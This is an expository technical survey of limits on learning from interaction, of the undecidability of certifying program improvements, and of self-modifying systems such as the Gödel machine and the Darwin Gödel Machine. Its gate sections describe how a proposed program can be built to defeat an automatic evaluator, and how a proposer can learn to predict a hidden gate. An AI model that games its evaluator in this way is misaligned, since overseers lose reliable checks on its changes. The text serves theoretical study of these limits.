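The difficulty also depends on what the learner may ask. Suppose it can choose the strings, and each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, even when the learner repeats a question. To test one position, it can submit a string with a single 1 in that position 25 times and take the majority answer. After 25,000 questions it has tested all 1,000 positions, with less than a 0.02% chance of any mistake.

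## Lower bounds on learning from interaction

A learner that gets noisy answers needs many observations even if it chooses every question itself. A system that is open to data, feedback and hardware still needs a minimum number of observations, and it usually loses some reward while making them. How many it needs depends on what it knows at the start and on whether it can recover from its mistakes.

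### Telling two options apart

Suppose a tutoring program can explain fractions in two ways. After one explanation 50% of students solve the next problem, and after the other 51% do. The program tries each explanation on n students and compares the success rates. Chance makes the observed difference vary, with a standard error of

√((0.50 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.49)/n) ≈ √(0.5/n)

A conventional test sets two requirements. At 5% significance, it may report a difference in only 5% of cases where the explanations are equally good, so it must ignore any difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. At 80% power, it must detect the real difference 80% of the time, which means that the real difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. The real difference, d, must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors, which gives

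n = 0.5 × (2.80/d)²

For d = 0.01, n is about 39,000, so the program needs about 78,000 students in total.

| Success rates | Trials of each option |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 390 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,600 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,000 |
| 50% and 50.5% | 157,000 |

The random error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials, so the program needs four times as many students to detect a difference half as large. If each improvement to a system is half as large as the one before, confirming the tenth takes about 260,000 times as many trials as confirming the first.

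Allocating the trials more cleverly does not remove this square. In *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004) consider a learner that must find an option within ε of the best of K options, with probability at least 1 − δ. Earlier work had shown that a number of trials proportional to (K/ε²) ln(1/δ) is enough. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that no strategy can do better in general, apart from a constant factor. The number of trials grows comparatively slowly with the certainty required, since cutting the chance of error from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it.

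Comparing two options on the same cases can help more. The calculation above assumes that each explanation goes to different students. If two versions of a program attempt the same tasks and get different results on only 5% of them, about 3,900 tasks are enough to detect a difference of one percentage point, because the other 95% no longer add noise to the comparison.

### Repeated choice

A learner often has to earn rewards while still finding out which option is best. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, mention clinical trials, where doctors choose among treatments of unknown effectiveness for a long series of patients. The problem is usually called the multi-armed bandit, after slot machines.

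The player described earlier tried two machines, which pay out on 60% and 40% of plays, 50 times each and then settled on the one that looked better. The worse machine has about a 2% chance of looking better at that point, and a player who never checks again would lose an average of 0.2 coins on every later play. Averaged over all cases, this adds about 4,000 coins of regret over a million plays. To avoid it, the player has to keep testing the machine that seems worse, though less and less often.

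Lai and Robbins proved how much testing is necessary. For a large number of plays, T, the regret is at least about

ln T × Σ (p* − pⱼ)/D(pⱼ‖p*)

where p* is the success rate of the best option, pⱼ is the success rate of option j, and the sum covers every option worse than the best. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here with natural logarithms. The theorem applies to strategies whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the success rates are. This excludes a player who always uses the same machine and has no regret if it happens to be the best.

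The logarithm arises because a good machine can have a run of bad luck. If the player tries a 60% machine m times, the probability that its results look typical of a 40% machine is roughly e^(−mD), where D is about 0.081. A mistake could affect all T plays, so this probability must fall to about 1/T, which requires m = (ln T)/D. Over a million plays, the player must therefore try the worse machine about 170 times, for a regret of about 34 coins, and both figures only double over a trillion plays.

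Some strategies come close to this minimum. Lai and Robbins' own strategy usually plays the option with the best average so far, but tries another option if that option's success rate could plausibly be as high. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves limits on the regret of a related method, and the leading terms of these limits match the Lai–Robbins bound.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved a bound that grows faster. For any K options and T rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1, there is a way of assigning rewards that makes every learner's expected regret at least

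min{√(KT), T}/20

With ten options and a million rounds, this bound is about 158. The two bounds are compatible because Lai and Robbins hold the success rates fixed as T grows, while Auer and colleagues choose the hardest rates for each T, and these get closer together as T grows.

A comparison of two similar worlds shows why some loss is unavoidable. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) outlines the argument, which works as follows for four options and 10,000 rounds:

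1. In world A, every option succeeds half the time. The learner must choose at least one option no more than 2,500 times on average.
2. World B is the same, except that this option succeeds 51% of the time.
3. In 2,500 trials, the option succeeds about 1,250 times in world A and 1,275 times in world B. Chance alone typically shifts either number by about 25, so the learner can't reliably tell which world it is in.
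4. If it behaved in world B exactly as in world A, it would choose a worse option about 7,500 times and lose 0.01 each time, or 75 rewards in total.

The evidence reveals a little, so a learner may lose less than 75, but the formula guarantees a loss of at least 10 in the worst case. A much larger difference between the options would be easier to notice, and a much smaller one would matter less.

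These bounds assume that the learner sees only the reward from the option it chose. If it also saw the rewards of all the other options, the unavoidable regret would grow with √(T ln K) instead of √(KT). For 1,000 options, that is about a twelfth as much regret, ignoring constants.

### Environments with states

A slot machine is the same after every play, but in many tasks an action changes the situation the learner faces next. A Markov decision process models such a task with a set of states. The current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward.

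Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how easily a learner can move around such an environment by its diameter, D (unrelated to the divergence above). For any two states, some strategy gets from one to the other in at most D steps on average. With S states, A actions in each and T steps, they prove that in the worst case regret is at least proportional to

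√(DSAT)

For example, a robot that can move in four directions on a 10-by-10 grid has 100 states and a diameter of 18. Over a million steps, √(DSAT) is about 85,000. The regret that their own algorithm guarantees is larger by a factor of about √(DS), or 42 for the robot. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this guarantee is uninformative until the robot has taken about 13 million steps, because until then the maximum regret it allows exceeds all the reward available.

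The lower bound applies to a robot that must be ready for any environment of this size, including ones where moving left sometimes leads to the far corner. A robot that already knows it is on an ordinary grid has much less to learn.

### Combination locks

In some environments, a learner can make thousands of attempts and never see a reward. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the standard example, called a combination lock. The learner receives a reward only after the last of H steps, and only if it took the right action at every step.

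If there are A actions at each of H steps, a random attempt succeeds with probability 1/Aᴴ. With two actions and 20 steps, this is one in 1,048,576, the same as the chance of guessing the 20-bit key. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a lock with ten actions and 100 steps, where the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

The rewards can also be misleading. In the lock that *Hybrid RL* (2022) uses for its experiments, a learner gets 0.1 for its first wrong action and 1 for completing the whole sequence. A learner that repeats whatever has brought reward so far will keep getting 0.1 instead of 1.

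The exponential number applies to blind search. If the learner can see its progress, it can try each action until it finds the correct first one, then repeat that action and search for the next. For the lock with ten actions and 100 steps, this takes at most 1,000 attempts.

A learner that explores at random can also succeed if somebody gives it shorter locks first. *TorsionNet* (2020) analyses a series of locks in which each lock adds one step to the previous one and keeps its correct actions. The number of samples grows roughly as AH³, instead of 2ᴴ for random exploration of the full lock. With two actions (A = 2) and 20 steps (H = 20), these expressions give 16,000 and about a million, though they leave out constants and logarithms. The shorter locks provide external information, because each one lets the learner check part of the answer.

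It matters a great deal whether the learner can see its position. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies locks in which each state can produce many different observations, so the learner doesn't know which ones mean it is on the right path. It proves that learning can take an impractical number of samples even if the learner can simulate any action in any state, or can restart from a helpful range of states.

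*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) shows that a lock can remain hard to learn even when the learner can restart partway through. It divides H steps into √H blocks of √H steps, with the same secret sequence in every block. Decoy states also advance when the learner acts correctly, so restarts do not reveal the sequence one digit at a time. The number of samples needed still grows exponentially with block length. For 400 steps, the sequence has 20 binary digits, or about a million possibilities.

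### What the learner knows at the start

One demonstration can replace the whole search. If the lock has 100 steps with ten possible actions at each, a recording of someone opening it contains the full sequence, which is about 332 bits. The exponential bound no longer applies to a learner with this recording, even though the lock is the same.

Demonstrations are less decisive when many answers are acceptable and the learner doesn't know what made the demonstrated one good. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025), a learner answers T questions and sees a demonstrated answer to each, but never sees its own rewards. It knows only that the true reward function belongs to a set R. Even if the demonstrations are imperfect, its regret grows no faster than

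√(T ln|R|)

where |R| is the number of functions in the set. For 10,000 questions and a million candidate functions, the expression is about 372. A thousand times as many candidates raise it only to about 455. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) proves that regret stays below a fixed limit, however many questions there are, if the learner may give several answers to each question and only the best one counts. This is an upper limit for an easier task, since somebody else has to pick out the best answer.

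A pretrained model is another kind of prior knowledge. Suppose a model has learned enough from text or recordings to choose the correct action at each step of the 100-step lock 90% of the time. It then opens the lock about once in 38,000 attempts, compared with once in 10¹⁰⁰ for random guesses. If it chose correctly only 50% of the time at each step, it would need about 10³⁰ attempts.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two requirements that this example combines: the number of times the learner queries a reward source, such as a proof checker, and the number of responses it draws from the model, which they use to measure computation. They define the coverage coefficient, C, as the probability of a response under the best permitted model divided by its probability under the starting model, taking the response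 for which this ratio is largest. If the best permitted model gives a proof a probability of one half and the starting model gives it one in a million, C is at least 500,000.

They find that good coverage is not necessary for learning from few rewards. An earlier method that deliberately explores needs at most a number of rewards proportional to

d² ln(1/δ)/ε²

where d is the number of adjustable quantities in the model, ε is the permitted shortfall from the best model and δ is the chance of failure. This number doesn't depend on C. But nobody knows how to run that method quickly, and Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage makes some computation unavoidable. When d is large enough, any method in their setting must draw a number of responses at least proportional to the smaller of C and an exponential in 1/β, where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The only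 exception is a method that asks for rewards on at least an eighth of all possible responses.

The proof hides one good response among many. The learner can draw from the starting model until that response turns up, which takes about C draws, or it can try different settings of the d quantities until one makes the response likely. The number of settings grows exponentially with d. As with the sharpening bound, the difficulty depends on what the starting model already makes likely.

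Foster and colleagues also give a method, SpannerSampling, that needs few rewards and computation that grows only as a fixed power of C. It draws many pairs of responses but collects rewards only for pairs that differ in some way from those already scored. Extra computation therefore doesn't require extra feedback, which is useful when each reward is slow or expensive to obtain.

These theorems cover a simple family of models, in which d numbers rescale the starting model's probabilities. Under a further assumption about the best model, a method that explores one word at a time can replace coverage of the whole response with coverage of each step. For the model that is right 90% of the time at each step of the lock, this would reduce the factor from about 38,000 to about 1.1.

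### Irreversible mistakes

Every bound discussed so far assumes that a learner can try something, see that it was wrong and try again. Jaksch and colleagues' theorem does this by assuming a finite diameter. If one state has no way out, the diameter is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, explain the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell. An agent chooses once between two actions. One leads to Heaven, where reward is high forever, and the other to Hell, where it is low forever. The agent has no way to tell which is which. If it takes the left action with probability q, it goes to Hell with probability q in one possible world and 1 − q in another where the actions are swapped. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more. If Heaven pays 1 per step and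 Hell pays 0, the expected regret in that world is at least T/2 over T steps.

As with the secret key, a better program can't help without evidence. The proof needs only two worlds. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that traps make low regret impossible even when the learner is considering only a finite list of environments. An agent could avoid the risk by never trying anything new, but then it would never reach Heaven in the worlds where only an untried action leads there.

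Some theorems appear to avoid the problem by changing what counts as regret. Plaut and colleagues note that if an agent is judged only on how well it acts in the states it reaches, an agent in Hell counts as successful, since all its actions are equally bad. Other theorems assume that somebody periodically resets the agent, or that it already knows a safe strategy.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that sees a new input in each round and may ask a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and these chances multiply, so an agent with a 99.9% chance in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The agent never observes these chances, but it can assume that an action that was safe for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one.

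That assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the inputs into sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section doesn't help with the others. For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and it guesses wrongly in about half of those. If each mistake adds an average of 0.0025 percentage points of risk, the agent's chance of surviving all of its roughly 450,000 mistakes is about one in 77,000.

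The result changes if the mentor's strategy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary settings, where mistakes are recoverable. The agent can then use a two-part method:

- It keeps a weight for each candidate strategy, occasionally asks the mentor at random and lowers the weight of strategies that disagree with the answer.
- It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier one for which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take.

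The extra risk compared with the mentor then falls to zero as the number of rounds grows, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question. However, the guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If n numbers describe each input, the upper limit on the risk falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), so halving it takes about eight times as many rounds for n = 1 and two million times as many for n = 10. The agent may do better than this limit in practice.

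The 2025 paper extends the result to environments with states, where an action can permanently close off some possibilities and the agent must earn rewards as well as survive. The agent's average loss per step compared with the mentor tends to zero, and it asks the mentor for help less and less often. The result doesn't guarantee that the agent does better than the mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* proves nearly optimal performance with an imperfect mentor, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But it assumes finitely many states and possible environments.

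*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. The agent acts only if the input is close enough to familiar ones that a mistake can't be catastrophic. If the inputs are independent draws from one source, the agent's average regret tends to zero. If every input is far from anything familiar, no agent can achieve this, because there is no safe way to start exploring. The method also requires that doing nothing be safe, as it is for a program that declines to answer but not for a car that stops on a motorway.

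### Speed and final level

If regret grows as ln T or √T, regret per step approaches zero as T grows, so the learner's average reward approaches the best possible. But in an environment with traps, a single mistake can lower that average permanently.

| Result | Limit on speed | Limit on the final level |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two options | Trials grow with 1/d² | None, since enough trials reveal any difference |
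| Repeated choice | Total regret grows at least with ln T, or with √(KT) in the worst case | None, since the average loss can tend to zero |
| States with a finite diameter | Total regret grows at least with √(DSAT) in the worst case | None, for the same reason |
| Blind search of a combination lock | Attempts grow with Aᴴ | None in principle |
| Traps without help or prior knowledge | Not the main limit | A permanent loss in at least one possible world |
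| Traps with a mentor | The agent must keep asking, though less often | The guarantee may reach only the mentor's level |

When the budget is limited, a limit on how fast a system improves can also limit how capable it finally becomes. A company with the budget for 39,000 trials of each version of a program will often miss improvements smaller than one percentage point. Similarly, a lock that takes 10¹⁰⁰ attempts to open will stay shut in practice, although a blind search would eventually open it.

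### Experiments that take time

The bounds give a minimum number of trials, and the time required depends on how quickly those trials can be run. A service with 100 million conversations per day could complete the 78,000 trials of the tutoring test in about a minute if every result arrived immediately. A laboratory that runs one trial per day would need more than 200 years.

Running trials in parallel helps less when the result of one determines what to try next. Suppose many copies of a learner work on the lock with ten actions and 100 steps. They can see their positions, and they share their results after each round. Ten copies can try every action at the current step, so they are sure to learn one step per round. To be sure of learning two steps per round, they need to try all 100 pairs of actions, which takes 100 copies.

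| Copies | Rounds that are always enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 34 |
| 1,000,000 | 17 |

With ten or more copies, halving the number of rounds requires squaring the number of copies. If each round takes a week, a million copies still need about four months.

Some results also take a fixed time to appear, which a faster computer can't shorten. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients per year with two treatments, one that works for 60% of patients and one that works for 40%, and it takes a year to see whether a treatment has worked. The hospital has no evidence to guide its choices in the first year. If it divides the patients equally, about 100 fewer recover than if everyone had received the better treatment.

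Faster thinking speeds up only the thinking part of research. If each cycle takes nine days of analysis and a one-day experiment, faster analysis can make the cycle at most ten times as fast. A better researcher might also choose more informative experiments and so need fewer cycles. An accurate simulator could replace some of the experiments, but its builders would need real measurements to check its accuracy.

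## Why no general test can tell whether a modified program is better

With enough trials, a learner can detect any difference between two options on the cases it tries. But a program can receive infinitely many inputs, so no finite set of trials covers them all. The alternative is to work out from the code which of two programs is better. This is easy for some pairs, but no single program can do it for every pair.

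### A reduction from the halting problem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts. If a program H could, one could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will halt and halts if H predicts that D will run forever. H's prediction about D would therefore be wrong.

Comparing programs is at least as hard. Take any program M and a simple task: given a whole number t, return t + 1. Now write two programs for this task:

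- The old program always returns 0, which is wrong for every t from 0 upwards.
- The new program first runs M for t steps. It returns 0 if M has halted by then, and t + 1 if not.

If M never halts, the new program is right on every input and so better than the old one on all of them. If M halts after, say, 5,000 steps, the new program is wrong from t = 5,000 onwards and no better than the old one on those inputs. If a program could decide, for every pair, whether the second was better on all inputs, it could also decide whether any given M halts, which is impossible. Both programs always finish, so the difficulty does not come from candidates that run forever.

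For example, let M search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding one, so the new program would pass any test that anyone could run today. Deciding whether the new program is better on all inputs would settle the conjecture. No number of passed tests can show that it is better, because a single later failure would show that it is not.

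### What the proof leaves open

Many individual pairs of programs are still easy to compare. Suppose an old program adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and a new one computes n(n + 1)/2. We can prove that their answers agree for every n, without testing any inputs, by pairing the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. For n = 1,000,000, the new program needs three operations instead of about a million.

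A change can also be an improvement even if nobody ever proves that it is. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the new program in the earlier example is better than the old one on every input, so a system that installed it would have improved.

### Rice's theorem and more data

Henry Rice proved a general version of this result in 1953. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide in every case which ones have it. Once the old program is fixed, "better than the old program on all inputs" is such a property. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, or of how the program runs, such as whether it finishes within 1,000 steps.

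More data doesn't help, because the code of the two programs already determines which is better, just as the published hash determined the secret key. The search for the key was sure to end, but there is no limit on how long a search for the better program might have to run. Adding a million test results to the comparison program produces another program, which the theorem also covers. Data can still help predict which program will do better on the tasks it meets in practice.

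### The proposer and the gate

Moser and colleagues apply these ideas to a loop in which a proposer suggests a changed program and an automatic gate accepts or rejects it. The gate could be a test suite, a reward model or an automated reviewer, but it must always reach a decision. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

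No gate can accept every improvement and reject every other change. The proof uses a simple score: a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program outputs 0. The proposer submits a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts the candidate, it has accepted a change that is no improvement. If it rejects the candidate, it has rejected an improvement. The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, provided that some program scores higher than another.

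The problem remains even if the gate can read the proposer's code and only has to find one improvement on the proposer's list, when the list contains one. The proposer can list one candidate followed by endless copies of the current program. The candidate outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise. The gate is therefore wrong whether it picks the candidate, picks a copy, or reports that the list contains no improvement.

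Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the proof techniques are old and that their first theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate and resembles a model learning to exploit its evaluator. The theorem about searching a list goes beyond Rice's because it does not require the gate to classify every program.

### Random, hidden and changing gates

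A gate might flip coins so that the proposer can't predict its decision. Moser and colleagues consider a random gate that always finishes and is wrong at most a third of the time on any pair. If it flips at most ten coins, an ordinary program could run it on all of the at most 1,024 possible sequences of flips and take the majority decision, which would always be correct. That program would be a perfect deterministic gate, which cannot exist, so the random gate cannot exist either.

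Hiding the gate's code makes the defeating candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. Secrecy may also become less effective, because a proposer can learn to predict the gate from which changes pass. A gate that changes its behaviour over time has the same weakness, since each of its possible states amounts to a fixed gate with its own defeating candidate.

The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because they cover only fully automatic procedures. People may not be able to make the decision perfectly either. A reviewer comparing the two programs in the Goldbach example would have no known way to tell which is better.

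### Restrictions that restore a reliable gate

Limits on testing remove undecidability. Suppose the proposer submits at most 100 candidates, producing each takes at most a million steps, and the score counts only what a program outputs within a million steps. The gate can then run everything in about 201 million simulated steps. It accepts only candidates that improve this limited score, and it finds one if any of the 100 does. The limits may vary as long as the gate can compute them in advance.

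The candidate built to defeat the gate no longer does so, because it has to run the gate inside itself, which takes more than a million steps. It runs out of time, scores 0 and is correctly rejected.

Moser and colleagues extend this result to agents that interact with an environment, if the numbers of steps, actions and observations are finite and all probabilities and rewards are known fractions. The gate can then calculate an agent's exact expected reward by following every possible history. A decidable comparison may still be impractical, because the number of histories grows from about a million with two possible observations at each of 20 steps to 10²⁰ with ten.

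Even a perfect gate can accept changes that make a program worse if its score counts only answers given within a time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which each version solves one more task quickly but fails one more task altogether. The table shows an example with ten tasks.

| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Gate's score | Tasks solved with unlimited time |
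|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because its score rises each time. This happens even if the proposer is not trying to deceive the gate. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

The distinction between limited and unlimited behaviour also matters for *The Relativity of AGI*, which defines general intelligence relative to a collection of tasks, how often each occurs, a performance measure and a resource budget. The paper uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can certify general intelligence in every case, and concludes that self-improvement schemes that depend on such certification are "ill-posed".

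Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run without limit, while the agents in this definition must stay within a budget. If there are finitely many tasks with known frequencies, and the environments meet Moser and colleagues' conditions, a gate can simulate each agent on every task and calculate the result. The proof therefore doesn't establish its conclusion for all agents with limited resources.

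### What self-revision can compute

Lu (2026) proves in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* that a self-improving program cannot escape these limits by rewriting its own method of improvement. Let A stand for all the outside sources of answers the system can consult, such as a database or a sensor. If each revision is computable with access to A, then an ordinary program with access to A can decide every question the self-revising system can. The ordinary program stores the system's solver, evaluator and improver as data, carries out each revision in turn and runs the final solver.

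Self-revision therefore can't solve the halting problem for programs that consult A. Access to another source, E, can extend what the system can decide, but only to questions computable from A and E together. A program that merely forwards questions to a new database may gain abilities that no rewriting could have provided.

The theorem does not limit practical improvement, because it does not cover speed, memory or accuracy on particular tasks. Exhaustive search and the Held–Karp algorithm can answer exactly the same questions about the shortest route through 20 cities, but Held–Karp is far faster. Lu describes an agent that keeps adding answers to a table. The range of questions the agent answers quickly can grow forever, although a slower program could have answered them all from the start.

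### When a system can stop asking its teacher

Lu also asks when a system that has learned from a teacher can stop consulting it and be certain of answering every future question correctly. In one example, the teacher applies a secret rule to the last three binary digits of a number. The rule selects a subset of those digits and returns 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are 1s, and 0 otherwise. Each digit is either selected or not, so there are eight possible rules.

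Suppose the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6. Two of the possible rules give the same answers to all three questions:

| Number | Last three binary digits | Rule that selects the last two digits | Rule that selects only the first digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

The question about 6 was wasted, because its answer always follows from the answers for 3 and 5. If the learner asks about 1 instead, only one rule remains. The learner can then answer correctly for every whole number without the teacher.

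This certainty depends on knowing in advance that only the last three digits matter. Lu proves that no general procedure can work out such a specification from arbitrary programs, even when there are only two candidates. Suppose one candidate always answers 0, and the other answers 1 on input t if a program M has halted within t steps. The procedure would have to supply a finite list of test inputs that reveals any difference between the two. We could then run the second candidate on that list. M halts if the candidate ever answers 1 and never halts otherwise, so the procedure would solve the halting problem.

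The difficulty arises only because the two candidates might be equivalent. If they are known to differ, a program can try inputs in turn until it finds a difference. The result also applies to tests that must be certain about every input, so a system that can tolerate occasional errors may be able to stop testing earlier.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a self-improving system that changes itself only when it has a proof. It works as follows:

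1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for solving problems and another that searches for proofs.
2. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, what is known about the environment and the utility it should maximise.
3. It searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would give higher expected utility than continuing to search.
4. When it finds such a proof, it runs the new program, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof search.

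The alternative in step 3 includes every better change the machine might find later by waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the machine's axioms are consistent, any change it makes is globally optimal given those axioms and its definition of utility. The machine can also record its observations as theorems, so it is open to data.

A Gödel machine must ignore improvements that it can't prove. Moser and colleagues show that any gate that relies on a fixed, sound proof system misses infinitely many improvements. A program could list every change that the gate would ever accept by generating all possible proofs. But no program can list every true improvement. Replacing a program that runs forever with one that outputs 1 is an improvement under their score, so a program that listed every improvement could also list every program that never halts, which is impossible. If the gate missed only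 finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of accepted changes would complete it, so the gate must miss infinitely many.

An engineer would still make many of the missed improvements. For example, an engineer would replace a program that had produced nothing for a year without first proving that it never would. Schmidhuber points out that Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many inputs, whereas a real machine handles a limited number of events in its lifetime. He also notes that the machine doesn't need to calculate the exact value of a change. It may be easy to prove, for instance, that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the short time needed to install the faster version.

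### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Another problem arises when a system must approve a successor that will make its own decisions by finding proofs. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* defines one such system's trust in another as a formal proof that the other's conclusions will be true. A system cannot generally have this trust in a successor that uses the same proof system.

The reason is Löb's theorem. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it for any proof system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If the system proves "if X is provable, then X is true", it also proves X itself. The proof uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then X is true":

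1. Suppose that L is provable. The system can then prove that L is provable, and it can also prove what L means. Together these give a proof of X.
2. By assumption, X is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, X is true.
3. That is exactly what L means, so the system has proved L.
4. The system can therefore prove that L is provable, and X follows.

Suppose a machine acts only after proving that the action is safe, and is to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't predict which actions the successor will consider, so to approve the successor, it tries to prove for every action that if the successor proves the action safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, a machine that proved this would also prove every action safe, including dangerous ones. A machine with a sound proof system therefore can't prove this.

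The machine may still be able to trust a successor with a weaker proof system. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that a long line of machines would then need weaker and weaker systems, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. For example, suppose a machine starts with ten extra axioms, each of which lets it trust the system without that axiom. If each successor gives up one axiom, the tenth successor has none left.

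Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in 2013. The post announcing their work, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, uses "tiling" for agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The obstacle limits what a machine can prove in advance about its successor's reasoning. The successor may still be safe and more capable, and the first machine may be able to prove that particular actions by the successor are safe.

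### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest approach is to stop the successor from acting on its own. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests making it an assistant that only proves theorems. The first machine can check each proof itself, so it never has to trust all of the assistant's future conclusions at once. The paper also proposes a solution that lets the successor act, using a concept of which statements a system may assert. This concept behaves differently from ordinary provability.

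Another approach is to change the rules for reasoning about knowledge. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem from self-referential sentences and three conditions:

- If a system can prove both A and "A implies B", it can prove B, and the system knows this about itself.
- If a statement is provable, the system can prove that it is provable.
- Whenever the system proves a statement, it may conclude that the statement is provable.

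Common logics of knowledge and belief also include versions of these conditions, and they become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way. The paper presents two alternative logics that avoid the problem. Limiting a reasoner's memory and time does not by itself remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem still holds under those limits.

A system could also rely on probabilities instead of proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. They study agents that follow the policy they would have chosen before learning what situation they faced. If an agent chooses its entire policy at once and its utility depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because a policy without self-modification can produce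 the same behaviour and therefore the same utility.

This result avoids much of the original problem, which is how to trust a more capable successor whose actions the agent can't predict. Here the agent has already chosen everything its later self will do. Demski and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that makes one choice at a time, but such an agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must twice choose between a green and a red button, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red the other time, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green only $2, so it presses red, although pressing green both times would be best.

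Their theorem for this agent assumes that such coordination failures do not happen. They call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and describe their results as mathematical sketches, so there is still no general account of when one agent can trust a more capable successor. In practice, developers can judge successors by their test results. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, does this with benchmarks.

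## Accepting changes on finite evidence

A gate based on test results usually keeps a change if the new version scores better on a finite set of tasks. A time limit makes the comparison decidable, but a useless change can still pass by luck. How often that happens depends on how many tasks the gate uses, how many changes it tests and whether it reuses the same tasks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

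Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with coding benchmarks. Their system started with a single coding agent, a short program that gave a language model one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The model's weights never changed. Each of the 80 rounds had four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
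2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts benchmark tasks, and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

This gate is loose because an agent can join the archive with a lower score than its parent. Its score only affects how often it later becomes a parent. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python projects, the lineage that led to the best agent included two such drops. A gate that required a higher score every time would have ended that lineage at the first drop.

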